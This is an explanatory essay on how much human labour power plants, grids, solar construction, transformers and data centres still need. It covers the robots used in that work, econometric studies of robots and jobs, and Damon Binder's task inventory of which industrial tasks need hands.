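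## Power plants and grids: what field trials and staffing figures show

Chip factories and data centres stop when their electricity fails. Supplying it involves running power plants, maintaining them, maintaining the grid, and building new capacity. Machines already do most of the work of running plants, but people still do most of the maintenance and construction, which employ far more workers.

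Private companies that generate electricity in the United States had about 161,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A broader government count, reported in MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew*, also includes people who build power plants and make their equipment. It lists 919,000 jobs in power generation and another 1.5 million in moving and storing energy, including natural gas. The two counts use different methods, but they suggest that only about one in six generation jobs is at a company that operates plants.

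### Running a power plant

*Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies* (Jenson, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people work on site at typical American plants. The last column of the table adjusts these figures for how much each kind of plant actually produces over a year. One of the largest AI data centres needs an average of roughly 1,000 megawatts (MW).

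| Type of plant | On-site jobs per 100 MW of capacity | On-site jobs for an average output of 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 54 | 580 |
| Coal | 14 | 340 |
| Wind | 5 | 140 |
| Solar | 2 | 100 |
| Hydro | 3 | 90 |
| Gas | 4 | 70 |

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four employees, since a week has 168 hours. Jenson and colleagues' typical hydro plant has three employees and their solar farm has about one, so both of these quite ordinary power plants must run "lights-out", with nobody there, much of the time.

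Some hydro, solar and small gas plants can run without staff on site because they need little attention and can safely stop. Water and sunlight need no deliveries, and gas arrives through a pipe. A hydro plant's gates can close automatically when something goes wrong, and solar panels have almost no moving parts. A small gas plant that runs only at times of high demand can be started from a distant control room. If any of these plants develops a fault, it can shut down and stay off until a technician arrives. Coal plants need more people, partly because somebody has to handle the coal and ash.

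A nuclear reactor can also shut itself down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling has to keep working. A plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity produces about 3,000 MW of heat at full power and still around 30 MW several hours after shutdown. American rules require licensed operators in the control room, and the plants also employ armed guards, radiation specialists and emergency planners. Much of the crew is there because an accident could be so serious, rather than because machines can't handle routine operation.

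Staffing per megawatt also depends on plant size. The small Ginna plant in New York had 120 jobs per 100 MW in one of the surveys that Jenson and colleagues used, while four large plants in Illinois averaged 38. Utility Dive reported that NuScale, which designs small reactors, projected 270 operations jobs for a 924 MW plant with 12 reactors. That is 29 per 100 MW, about half the present average, but the projection comes from a company that wants to sell the plant.

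### Who looks after an unstaffed plant

Jenson and colleagues counted only people who work on site. American solar generating companies had about 16,900 employees at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The country has roughly 150,000 MW of large solar farms, so this is about 11 employees per 100 MW, nearly five times the on-site figure. Some of these employees are managers or developers of new projects, but others are technicians who travel between sites to replace failed electronics, repair the motors that tilt the panels and cut the grass.

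Permanent staffing figures also exclude temporary maintenance crews. A plant that runs with very few people day to day may need hundreds for a month every few years. A large gas turbine typically needs a major inspection after about 24,000 hours, or less than three years of continuous running. Technicians open the casing and replace parts that the hot gas has damaged. Nuclear plants stop every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and often bring in around a thousand contractors.

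### Inspecting and repairing power lines

Inspection is the easiest part of grid maintenance to automate because it requires only observation. In China's Hunan province, drones flying set routes now inspect every power line of 35 kilovolts and above, according to Hunan Daily (2026). The newspaper puts their efficiency at more than five times that of inspection on foot. If that means output per worker, the same inspections now need less than a fifth of the labour.

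Hunan's substations, which switch power between lines and change its voltage, increasingly run unattended too. Robots, cameras and sensors watch the equipment, and software reports anything unusual to a central control room, where staff can inspect it or operate switches remotely. The average customer's time without power fell by 43% from 2023 to 2025. But the grid company also improved its repair scheduling and did more work without switching lines off, so we can't tell how much the robots and drones contributed.

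Repairs are much harder. Crews often work on a live line so that customers keep their electricity. They wear insulating gloves or use long insulated poles, and a mistake can kill them. Several Chinese utilities now lift robots to the wires instead.

| Robot's task | Time by hand | Time with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a set of grounding rings, Tianshui | 60 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Testing the insulators on a 220-kilovolt tower, Taizhou | More than an hour | About half as long |
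| Replacing a damaged insulator on a 10-kilovolt line, Zhenjiang | Not published | 20 minutes |

China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) reports that 26 provincial and city power companies use the technology. The Taizhou robot spares technicians the climb, but trials on live lines were only starting when China Daily (2025) described it. China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025) reports that the Zhenjiang robot could find the wires and plan its own movements, though staff brought it to the fault and put it to work.

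None of these accounts includes the crew size before or after, so they show faster work but not how much labour the robots saved. If the crew in Tianshui stayed the same size, the robot cut labour at the pole by 58%, but it did not reduce travel time. Crews in Hunan, a province of more than 60 million people, do about 90,000 live-line jobs a year. Saving 35 minutes on each job would free about 52,000 crew-hours a year, equal to the full-time work of about 26 crews.

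Japan's experience suggests that such robots can be useful for a long time without replacing line workers. Kyushu Electric Power began using remotely controlled live-line robots around 1990. In July 2024 West Japan Railway introduced a newer machine for the overhead wires that power its trains. An operator in the truck watches through the machine's cameras on a headset and uses hand controls to move its two crane-mounted arms. The railway expected to need about 30% fewer workers for these jobs.

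Li reports in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* that State Grid, which runs most of China's grid, plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for roughly 6.8 billion yuan. Yang also reports the plan in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army*. The robots will do inspections, live-line work, emergency response and logistics, and will cost an average of 800,000 yuan (about $110,000) each. State Grid has more than a million employees, so the full purchase would add fewer than one robot for every 100 of them.

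### After a hurricane

Ordinary repairs come a few at a time, but a hurricane can break thousands of pieces of grid equipment in one night and block the roads to them. Hurricane Helene, which cut power to North Carolina's quartz mines in September 2024, also caused the worst damage in the history of Georgia Power, the largest utility in neighbouring Georgia. About 1.5 million of its customers lost power, and the company had to repair or replace more than 11,000 poles, more than 5,000 transformers and about 1,500 miles of wire.

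Georgia Power, which has fewer than 7,000 employees, assembled around 20,000 people, many from other states and Canada, and reconnected most customers within about a week. If those 20,000 people worked 16 hours a day for seven days, they put in about 2.2 million hours. That is about 200 hours for each damaged pole, though the total also covers all the other repairs.

A crew first has to find the damage and reach it. Workers may have to cut up a fallen tree that is holding a wire down under tension, and check that nobody's home generator is feeding power back into the line. Then they dig a hole, set a new pole, move the surviving equipment onto it and splice the wire. If the usual part has run out, they substitute another. If a truck can't get into someone's back garden, they carry the tools in and climb.

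Drones already help crews find damage, and automatic switches can route power around a broken section, reconnecting some customers within minutes, but neither can put up a pole. A machine could probably set a pole beside a clear road with existing technology, since trucks already do the digging and lifting. No one has shown that a robot can do the whole job in mud and among broken trees, where every site is different.

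Repairing storm damage also takes many workers for a short time. Georgia Power's recovery took perhaps a sixth of the hours its own staff work in a year, all within about a week. Utilities manage this by lending one another crews. Storm-repair robots would need other work, such as construction, for the rest of the year, and they would have to recharge in places with no electricity.

### Building solar farms

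Most of the labour a solar farm needs goes into building it. In 2024, 49% of American solar jobs were in construction and 4% were at utilities, according to Energy Department figures cited by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In Jenson and colleagues' model, building a 50 MW solar farm takes 172 worker-years, not counting panel manufacturing, while running it for 35 years with 1.2 people on site takes 42.

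Solar farm construction also suits robots, because it repeats the same few steps tens of thousands of times on open ground. A 250 MW farm can need 100,000 steel piles to hold up the panels, according to Freethink's *Massive autonomous robot is 3 to 5 times faster than a human*. Built Robotics, a San Francisco company, converts excavators to drive the piles. Its first model carried up to 200 piles, found each position by satellite and drove one every 73 seconds on average. When the company launched the machine, it estimated that two people using it could install 300 piles a day, compared with 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023).

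Results from building sites suggest a smaller advantage. The company now uses two excavators together, one to position the pile and the other to drive it. Its chief executive says that when they ran 24 hours a day, they did 2.5 times as much in a week as traditional methods, according to ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*. A week has 168 hours. If a human crew works 60 of them, the robots had 2.8 times as long, so they probably did more because they worked through the night, not because they were faster per hour.

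Nobody sits in the robots' cabs, but people bring piles and fuel, and trained operators manage the robots from a safe distance, according to Construction Equipment's *Blattner Deploys Robots on Solar Projects*. The builder Blattner signed a $75 million contract with Built Robotics after seven projects totalling more than 1,000 MW, according to The Robot Report's *Blattner awards Built Robotics $75M contract for physical AI* (2026). The contract is better evidence that the robots are useful than an estimate made at launch, but it doesn't show how many fewer workers Blattner needed.

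Maximo, which began inside the American power company AES, makes a robot that lifts solar panels onto their supports. The panels weigh about 80 pounds each, and a crew working by hand installs 250 to 300 a day, according to The Robot Report. An early version of the robot needed a tractor to tow it. By March 2026, four newer robots had installed 100 MW of panels at Bellefield in California. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that each robot can place more than one panel a minute and 400 to 500 per shift.

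The company doesn't give the crew size, but it says crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly twice the usual rate. At that rate, a robot placing 60 panels an hour would work with two or three people, and this step would need a little over half the usual labour.

The saving is much smaller as a share of the whole project's labour. Maximo recorded 180,000 installations at Bellefield. At 24 per person-hour, they would have taken 7,500 hours, compared with about 14,500 by hand, a difference of about three and a half worker-years. In Jenson and colleagues' model, building 100 MW takes 344 worker-years, so the robots would have saved about 1% of the labour. Even if the model's figure is three times too high, they saved about 3%. People still level the ground, dig trenches, lay cables, connect the panels and install the equipment that feeds power into the grid.

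Builders can also redesign the job. According to MIT News, Charge Robotics, a company founded by two MIT graduates, brings a portable factory to the site, where machines assemble whole sections of a solar farm. This moves work from the field into a controlled space, much as Tesla's unboxed process moves work out of the car body. Built Robotics wants to change the foundations by using heavier piles. People can handle piles of up to about 500 pounds, but its robots could use 800-pound ones, so a farm might need fewer piles.

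### Why people still wind transformers

New power plants and data centres also need large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the equipment. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, and makers usually design each one for a single site. Machines cut the steel for the core and turn the drum that the copper coils are wound on, but a person guides the copper.

The winder feeds several paper-wrapped copper strips onto the slowly turning drum. At set points the strips must swap places so that each carries an equal share of the current, and the winder bends these crossings by hand. The winder also inserts spacers that leave channels for cooling oil, and keeps the coil tight because a loose coil may collapse if a short circuit on the grid pushes the turns apart with great force. A small tear in the paper may cause a failure years later.

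A robot could probably learn to wind the copper in large transformers, since the work happens indoors and follows a drawing. But the drawing changes from one transformer to the next. Machines already wind much of the copper in the small transformers on street poles, because factories make thousands of the same model. Standard designs for large transformers would make automation much more worthwhile, but utilities would have to accept transformers that didn't quite suit their existing substations.

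In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American lead time at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. Orders spend most of that time in a queue. Manufacturers are short of factory space and special steel as well as skilled workers, so automatic winding alone wouldn't remove the delay. If electricity supply doubled every two years, a buyer facing a 128-week wait would have to order transformers today for a system 2.3 times the present size.

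### Inside the data centre

Software does most of the minute-to-minute running of a data centre. Technicians replace failed processors, drives, fans and power supplies, clean and reconnect the ends of optical cables, and install new racks. Other staff look after the pumps, chillers, batteries and backup generators.

Meta published unusually detailed failure records from training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. Software restarted it almost every time, and only three interruptions needed much manual work, but restarting a job on healthy machines does not repair the broken ones.

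The processors and their memory accounted for 220 of the interruptions, equivalent to about 9% of the processors failing in a year. Each server holds eight processors, so if failures were random and nobody replaced anything, about half the servers would have at least one bad processor after a year. This estimate is probably too high, since a restart fixes some faults and a server can sometimes run with seven processors. A data centre could run without staff for weeks with little effect, but it would lose a good deal of its capacity after a year without repairs.

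Microsoft has tested a data centre with no people in it. In 2018 it sealed 855 ordinary servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen and put it on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. When it raised the cylinder two years later, six servers had failed, compared with eight of the 135 in a matching group on land, so the underwater failure rate was about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft thought the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things both helped. AI servers run much hotter and fail more often, but the experiment shows that engineers can sometimes design for fewer repairs instead of building a robot to do them.

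Robots already do some of the handling. Tape libraries have used them since the 1980s to fetch cartridges, which are all the same shape, like the wafer carriers in a fab. The Chinese company Alibaba has a robot that can replace a failed hard drive in about four minutes. Cables are harder for robots to handle, for the same reasons as in a car. Nvidia has removed the cables and hoses from inside the computing trays of its Vera Rubin system, introduced in 2026, and says people can assemble and service them up to 18 times as fast. A tray that slides in and connects itself would suit a robot too. A plumber would still have to repair a leaking coolant pipe behind the racks.

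### Weeks, years and growth

Running a power grid for a few weeks takes surprisingly few people in the control rooms. In spring 2020, New York State's grid operator had 37 employees live beside its two control centres to avoid catching Covid-19, and they kept the system running. However, line crews and power-plant staff continued to work outside the centres.

Without those crews, the grid would gradually fail. An American customer loses power for more than five minutes about once a year on average, and often someone has to go and fix the cause. If every such outage were permanent and struck at random, about 8% of customers would have no power after a month and 63% after a year. Automatic switching would reduce those numbers, and one bad storm would increase them. Large data centres would keep power longer because they usually connect to high-voltage lines, which fail less often. But trees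 grow into those lines too, and the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, began with overgrown trees in Ohio.

With existing methods, companies could run nearly all plants except nuclear ones remotely and do most inspections by machine. This would remove only a small part of the sector's labour, because most of the work is repair and construction. A new system could remove much more of the labour. An AI company could put solar panels, batteries and a data centre on one site, connect them with short cables in accessible ducts rather than lines on poles in back gardens, install spare units and use parts that a machine can unplug and replace. I expect robots would handle most of the routine upkeep at such a site well before they could repair an ordinary town's power lines.

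The existing grid will need human workers the longest. The United States has more than 150 million utility poles, which crews have altered and patched for decades, and nobody will replace them all to suit robots. An AI industry with its own power supply could avoid much of that network, but its mines and suppliers would still depend on it unless they had their own supply too.

Most of the labour goes into building new capacity. If solar capacity grew by 20% a year, Jenson and colleagues' figures imply nearly 30 people building solar farms for every person working at a finished one. A robot that replaced every on-site operator would therefore help expansion less than one that saved a few per cent of the work of laying cables.

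## Robots and staffing: what statistical studies show

To find out whether robots reduce employment, economists compare many regions, industries or firms, some of which added far more robots than others. The records of a single factory or power plant aren't enough. A car plant may have fewer workers because of its robots, because it buys in more parts or because its cars sell badly, and the people it no longer needs may find work elsewhere. Economists generally find that robots reduce the labour needed per unit of output, but they disagree about the effect on total employment.

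### Five million robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, collects the robot counts behind much of this research. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number of robots in operation grew by 9% to 5 million, more than double the total seven years earlier. The IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 a year by 2029.

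China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. Its electronics industry took 96,400, its carmakers 78,900, and its metal and machinery firms 78,700 (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026). China's share of all robots in use is smaller. It was 43% at the end of 2024, when China had 2,027,000 robots (Xinhua, *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations*, 2025) out of about 4.66 million worldwide (Daily Guardian, *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*). Its 2025 installations probably raised that share to about 46%.

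These totals cover machines that companies can reprogram for several manual tasks and that work without an operator. They leave out cranes, conveyor belts and textile looms. The IFR counts warehouse vehicles separately, as service robots, so the 5 million excludes most of Amazon's million machines.

To compare countries of different sizes, the IFR divides the number of robots by the number of manufacturing workers. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* gives most of the 2025 figures in the table, and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) adds Sweden's.

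| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Workers per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| Sweden | 392 | 26 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

The ranking depends heavily on how governments count workers. China ranked third in the world for 2023, according to IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024). A year later it ranked 22nd because the IFR had switched to new official labour data, according to IFR's *robot density surges in europe asia and americas*. The world average also fell, from 162 to 132, although the number of robots rose. South Korea's figure then dropped from 1,220 for 2024 to 1,066 for 2025, even though the country installed 30,000 robots in 2025. The most likely reason is again a revised count of workers.

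### Why the densest industries still have more workers than robots

South Korea's car industry had 2,867 robots per 10,000 workers in 2021, more than any other country's, but it still had 3.5 workers for every robot.

The main reason for the gap is that people still do nearly all of the final assembly. Shifts also explain part of it, because a robot can work every shift, while each worker covers only one. A plant with two shifts and 3.5 workers per robot has fewer than two workers per robot on site at any one time. The worker count also includes engineers, managers and office staff.

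Robot density also misses a lot of automation. The overhead vehicles in chip factories, for example, are not industrial robots under the IFR's definition. An oil refinery can run with few workers and hardly any robots.

Robot density also does not show how close a factory is to running without people. Suppose a factory has 100 robots and 1,000 workers, a density of 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers. If better software let the factory run with 100 workers, its density would rise to 10,000 with no new robots. A country can also raise its density by closing its clothing factories, which employ many people and few robots, even if nothing changes in the factories that remain.

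### Comparing American regions

A simple comparison of places with many robots and places with few would be misleading. An employer may buy robots because business is booming, in which case robots and jobs grow together, or because it is struggling and needs to cut costs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, tried to get around this by estimating how many robots each American region would be expected to gain from its mix of industries. They divided the country into commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and calculated roughly

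*exposure to robots = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots the industry added per 1,000 workers)*

The job shares date from before the recent advances in robotics. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States, so that American events, such as a dispute at one carmaker, would not affect the measure. Suppose carmakers added 10 robots per 1,000 workers and furniture makers added 0.2. A region with 30% of its jobs in carmaking would have an exposure of 3 from that industry, while one with 30% of its jobs in furniture would have an exposure of 0.06. If jobs then grew more slowly in the first region, and nothing else explained the difference, robots would be the likely cause.

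Between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot reduced employment in its region by about six workers. That figure includes jobs lost in local shops and building firms when factory workers had less to spend. The national figure is smaller, about 3.3 workers per robot, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. A comparison between regions can't detect a benefit that all regions share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to calculate it with an economic model. The national figure therefore depends on more assumptions than the local one.

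MIT's Sloan business school puts the total US job loss from robots at about 400,000. Manufacturing alone lost about 3 million jobs between 1993 and 2007, so robots can explain only a small part of that decline.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether jobs were lost because the industries that bought robots were shrinking anyway. They found that the most exposed regions had not been doing unusually badly between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived. Robots still had a negative effect on jobs when they allowed for imports from China and when they checked whether the car industry alone was responsible. Other machinery and computing equipment did not have the same effect. These checks make that explanation much weaker, but they can't rule out some other worldwide change that hit the same industries in Europe and America.

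### Comparing industries in 17 countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, used the same kind of robot data but compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from the reasons for buying them, they measured how much of each industry's work before robots spread consisted of tasks that robots could take over, according to Equitable Growth's *Today’s Must-Must-Read*. An industry with a lot of lifting and welding had more reason to buy robots once they became good enough, whatever else was happening to it.

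Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. Over 14 years, that reduces the labour needed per unit of output by about 5%. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did.

This can be consistent with the American result because the two studies compare different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo's regional estimate includes lost business at local shops, which a comparison of industries may miss. Countries also adjust differently when factories employ fewer people, so total employment may fall or hold steady. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but local growth in other sectors made up for the loss.

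### How a firm can hire while its industry shrinks

Studies of individual firms in France, Spain, Canada, Denmark and the United States have mostly found that firms hire more people after they buy robots. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found the same in the Netherlands. They used trade records from 2009 to 2020 to identify firms that had imported robots and linked them to tax records on pay and hours. These firms produced about 15% more and employed about 4% more people than similar firms.

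Each unit of output therefore took about 10% less labour (1.04 ÷ 1.15 = 0.90). The firms hired because their output grew faster than the labour needed per unit fell.

Some of the extra output replaces what competitors used to sell. For example, an industry might have two firms, each with 100 workers making 1,000 units. If one buys robots and changes as the average Dutch adopter did, and total sales rise by only 1%, the other firm loses 13% of its sales.

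| | Units before | Workers before | Units after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 1,000 | 100 | 1,150 | 104 |
| Firm without robots | 1,000 | 100 | 870 | 87 |
| Industry | 2,000 | 200 | 2,020 | 191 |

The robot buyer has hired four people, but the industry has lost nine jobs. A study of the buyer alone would have concluded that robots create jobs. Total sales would have had to rise by 5.5% to keep all 200 jobs in the industry.

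Acemoglu and colleagues found that employment fell at Dutch firms whose competitors adopted robots. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French firms. Only 598 of them bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but these firms had about 20% of manufacturing employment. They grew at their competitors' expense, and overall, greater robot use was associated with fewer jobs. Amazon's steady headcount also covers only one firm, so it can't show how many jobs disappeared at the shops it competes with.

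It is harder to isolate the effect of robots in studies of firms than in studies of regions, because successful firms are more likely to buy robots. Some of the 4% growth in Dutch jobs might have happened without them. Import records are also a rough guide to robot use. Acemoglu and colleagues counted a firm as an adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, which is very little for industrial equipment. Other cut-offs gave similar results. A firm that bought a foreign robot through a Dutch dealer might not be counted as an adopter.

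Dutch tax records show which workers gained and which lost. Hourly pay fell by about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine manual work, and rose by about 3.4% for others. Much of that difference came from the kinds of people these firms employed. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same people over time, pay fell by 1% for the first group and rose by 1.5% for the second. The first group also worked fewer hours and were less likely to stay in work. We would expect this pattern if robots took over some tasks and made the remaining human tasks more valuable.

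### China, and robots that learn

Since most new robots go to China, the American estimates may be a poor guide to their effects today. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed Chinese households in places with different exposure to robots. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), employment was about 7.5% lower and hourly earnings were about 9% lower, but the people who kept working worked 14% more hours.

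The extra hours matter because headcount can fall without reducing the total amount of human work. If both estimates applied to the same workforce, total hours would have risen by about 5% (0.925 × 1.14 = 1.05). In that case, job counts alone would understate how much labour the factories still needed.

The American and 17-country data end in 2007 and the Dutch data in 2020, when industrial robots were mostly arms that repeated programmed motions. None of these estimates measures the effect of robots guided by vision-language-action models, which few factories used even in 2025.

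AI could change the results partly by making robots cheaper to set up. About two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to specialist firms that install, program and maintain it, according to figures that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite. If AI halved that part, the total cost would fall by a third, and robots would make sense for many jobs that are now too small or too varied to justify them. IFR already credits easier programming with opening up automation to new customers. The specialist firms' workers, like the toolmakers' engineers in chip factories, don't appear in the factory's own headcount.

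Cheaper robots would not necessarily destroy more jobs per robot. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a robot that costs only slightly less than the worker it displaces barely lowers prices, so few new jobs appear elsewhere. A much cheaper robot displaces the same worker but lowers prices more, which raises demand for the work that people still do. This second effect would disappear if machines could do everything.

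### Why the estimates can't be extended to zero

The estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot comes from a period when the United States added only about one robot per 1,000 workers, and firms presumably began with the jobs that robots did best. The estimate is therefore an unreliable basis for forecasting how many robots it would take to replace all of the nearly 13 million workers in American manufacturing, though simple division gives about 4 million more.

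The model behind the estimate shows why robots could have a larger proportional effect on employment when few jobs are left. In the model, a firm must complete a set of tasks in fixed proportions. Robots do a share θ of the tasks and people do the rest, so the labour needed per unit of output is proportional to 1 − θ. Automating another 1% of all tasks removes 1% of the labour when θ is zero, but a tenth of the remaining labour when θ is 90%. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that θ started at zero to derive the equation they estimated. That was a fair approximation for most industries in 1990, but it is of little use for a nearly unmanned factory.

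In the same model, a factory with no people produces nothing until θ reaches 100%, so a firm could automate 99% of its tasks and still fail Cotra's test of adequacy. Real factories are more flexible, since they can sometimes skip a task or put it off, as chip factories do with maintenance.

No country or industry in the data has come close to zero workers, so better statistics on today's firms would not show how a nearly unmanned industry behaves. The nearest cases are individual rooms, such as FANUC's machining halls at night, and company records don't separate these from the assembly workers, maintenance crews and offices that support them.

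## How much industrial work needs hands: task inventories

A task inventory is one way to estimate which jobs would be left in a nearly unmanned industry, which staffing records can't show. It lists the tasks people do in an industry and what a machine would need to take over each one. Damon Binder made one in 2026 for the industries that self-building machines would depend on. He found that about a third of the tasks need hands. He thinks today's machines could do most of those too, if an AI system as capable as a person controlled them.

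### From an economy to a list of tasks

Binder started with the US input-output tables, official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed tables cover about 400 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

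Binder used these to calculate which mix of industries would grow fastest if robots and computer chips replaced all the workers and the economy reinvested everything it made. *The AI industrial explosion* lists the main sectors.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
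| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | Not listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | Not listed | 0.5% |

The occupations that remain in the inventory are mostly heavy-industry trades, with almost none from restaurants, schools or law firms. Whether a robot could wait at tables or look after a baby is therefore irrelevant to this question.

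Binder then looked up those occupations in O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into detailed work activities. He weighted every activity by the number of people who do it and sorted the activities by what automating them would require. To locate the manual work, he multiplied each occupation's workforce by the fraction of its tasks that need hands. An occupation with 1,000 workers and 60% manual tasks, for example, would count as 600 workers' worth of manual work.

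| What the task requires | Approximate share | How a machine could do it |
|---|---|---|
| No body, or the task is unnecessary | 53% | Software does what a remote worker would do |
| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% | Sensors feed an AI system that sends the control signals |
| Looking, measuring or reading an instrument | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Hands, in a factory | 17% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled carriers |
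| Hands, outdoors | 11% | Construction machines with arms and interchangeable tools |
| Hands, in maintenance and repair | 6% | Mobile robots with a roughly human upper body |

The last three rows divide the 33% of tasks that need movement and dexterity. About half of that manual work is in factories, 32% is in the field and 18% is in maintenance and repair.

The first row is large partly because builders and metalworkers also record data, fill in forms and coordinate with one another, and their industries employ planners and engineers. Binder found that the remote jobs are somewhat less likely than American jobs in general to require a bachelor's degree, and far less likely to require a graduate degree.

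### A crane, a wiring harness and a pump

A crane operator watches the load and moves the controls. The crane does the lifting, so this task belongs with the 6% that involve operating machines. To do the operator's job, an AI system would need cameras and a connection to the controls. Automated cranes already stack shipping containers and move steel with nobody in the cab. On a building site, though, ironworkers also have to catch the hanging beam, line it up and bolt it in place, and automating the crane doesn't remove any of this outdoor manual work.

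Workers still assemble wire harnesses by hand, although Binder considers factories the easiest place to automate. Machines already cut and strip the wires, crimp on the connectors and wrap the finished bundle in tape. None can route a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only beginning to press single wires into clamps. Harnesses also come in so many variants that cheap labour has usually cost less than special machinery. Binder describes routing floppy objects as the one factory task that remains really hard to automate. He hopes AI models trained on video will help, because they are getting better at predicting how objects move.

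Replacing a pump combines several kinds of task. Noticing that it vibrates too much is perception, diagnosing the fault and ordering a new pump is remote work, and driving the pump to the site is machine operation. Only taking out the old pump and fitting the new one needs hands, but this can be very difficult in a cramped space. A bolt may have seized, and a person can push about three times as hard when braced against something solid as when standing free. Binder suggests that a robot could brace itself by clipping onto the structure or clamping onto a heavy wheeled weight.

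If a bolt is behind a flange, where neither a person nor a camera can see it, a mechanic can find it by touch. Today's grippers almost entirely lack this sense. Binder expects automation to lag longest on this kind of work.

### Ways round the hard tasks

Engineers can sometimes avoid a hard task by changing where people do it. With prefabrication, a factory builds and tests a complete unit, such as the room that holds a building's power equipment, and a crew sets it in place on the site. Workers do most of the wiring indoors at a bench instead of in a half-finished building.

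Repair by replacement does something similar for maintenance. If the pump were part of a module, a robot could pull out the module and slide in a spare. Another machine could repair the old pump in a workshop, or the owner could scrap it. Airlines and data centres already do many repairs this way.

Both methods work better with guide pins and connectors made for machines. Builders of undersea equipment already use fittings that remotely controlled vehicles can connect. In a new plant, designers could also lay cables in open runs that a machine can reach, so nobody would have to thread wire through a pipe.

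These changes make work easier to automate, but they don't eliminate it. A person or machine still has to wire the prefabricated room and repair the pump. The plant also needs spare modules and enough space to pull each one out. Old plants often have neither. Binder thinks their owners would scrap some equipment early and keep people to repair the rest.

Binder guesses that today's machines could not do a few per cent of the work. A larger amount would be possible but awkward, because it uses equipment designed for human hands.

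### What the percentages leave out

All these estimates assume an AI system that can do any remote job as well as a person. In August 2026 Binder wrote that current systems were not close to this and that he had failed to automate his own job. Binder also applies this assumption to manual tasks. He reasons that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, so an equally capable AI system should learn about as quickly. This is plausible for cranes and excavators but less certain for robot hands, because controlling contact requires very fast reactions and the robots in laboratory tests still often fail at simple handling.

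The percentages are also based on counts of tasks and workers, not measured hours. Suppose O*NET listed five tasks for a welder: reading the drawing, positioning the parts, welding them, inspecting the joint and recording the result. Positioning and welding need hands, so 40% of the tasks would be manual. But if those two tasks took seven hours of an eight-hour shift, 88% of the welder's time would be manual. The share of working time that needs hands could therefore be well above a third.

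Sorting the tasks also required judgment, because many could go in more than one category. If a tenth of the tasks in the "no body" row turned out to need a person on site with free hands, the manual share would rise from 33% to about 38%. The division into factory, field and maintenance work is even rougher, because Binder sorted whole occupations, even though factory workers do some repairs and maintenance workers do a lot of routine servicing.

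American job data may also understate some of the hardest work. The United States imports most of its wiring harnesses, many of them from Mexico, so its own factories employ relatively few people to make them. An economy that had to build everything itself would need many more.

The largest gap is in construction, which would be the biggest industry in Binder's self-building economy. He didn't grade its tasks one by one, but judged that the work is mostly coarse and heavy and that existing machines supply the force. He imagines something like a small demolition robot with interchangeable tools for the groundwork, and a boom lift with robot arms in place of the basket for work at height. Some such machines exist, including automatic trenchers, but there is no general construction robot to test. Robots at the Bellefield solar farm placed panels very quickly but saved only about 1% of the estimated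 construction labour.

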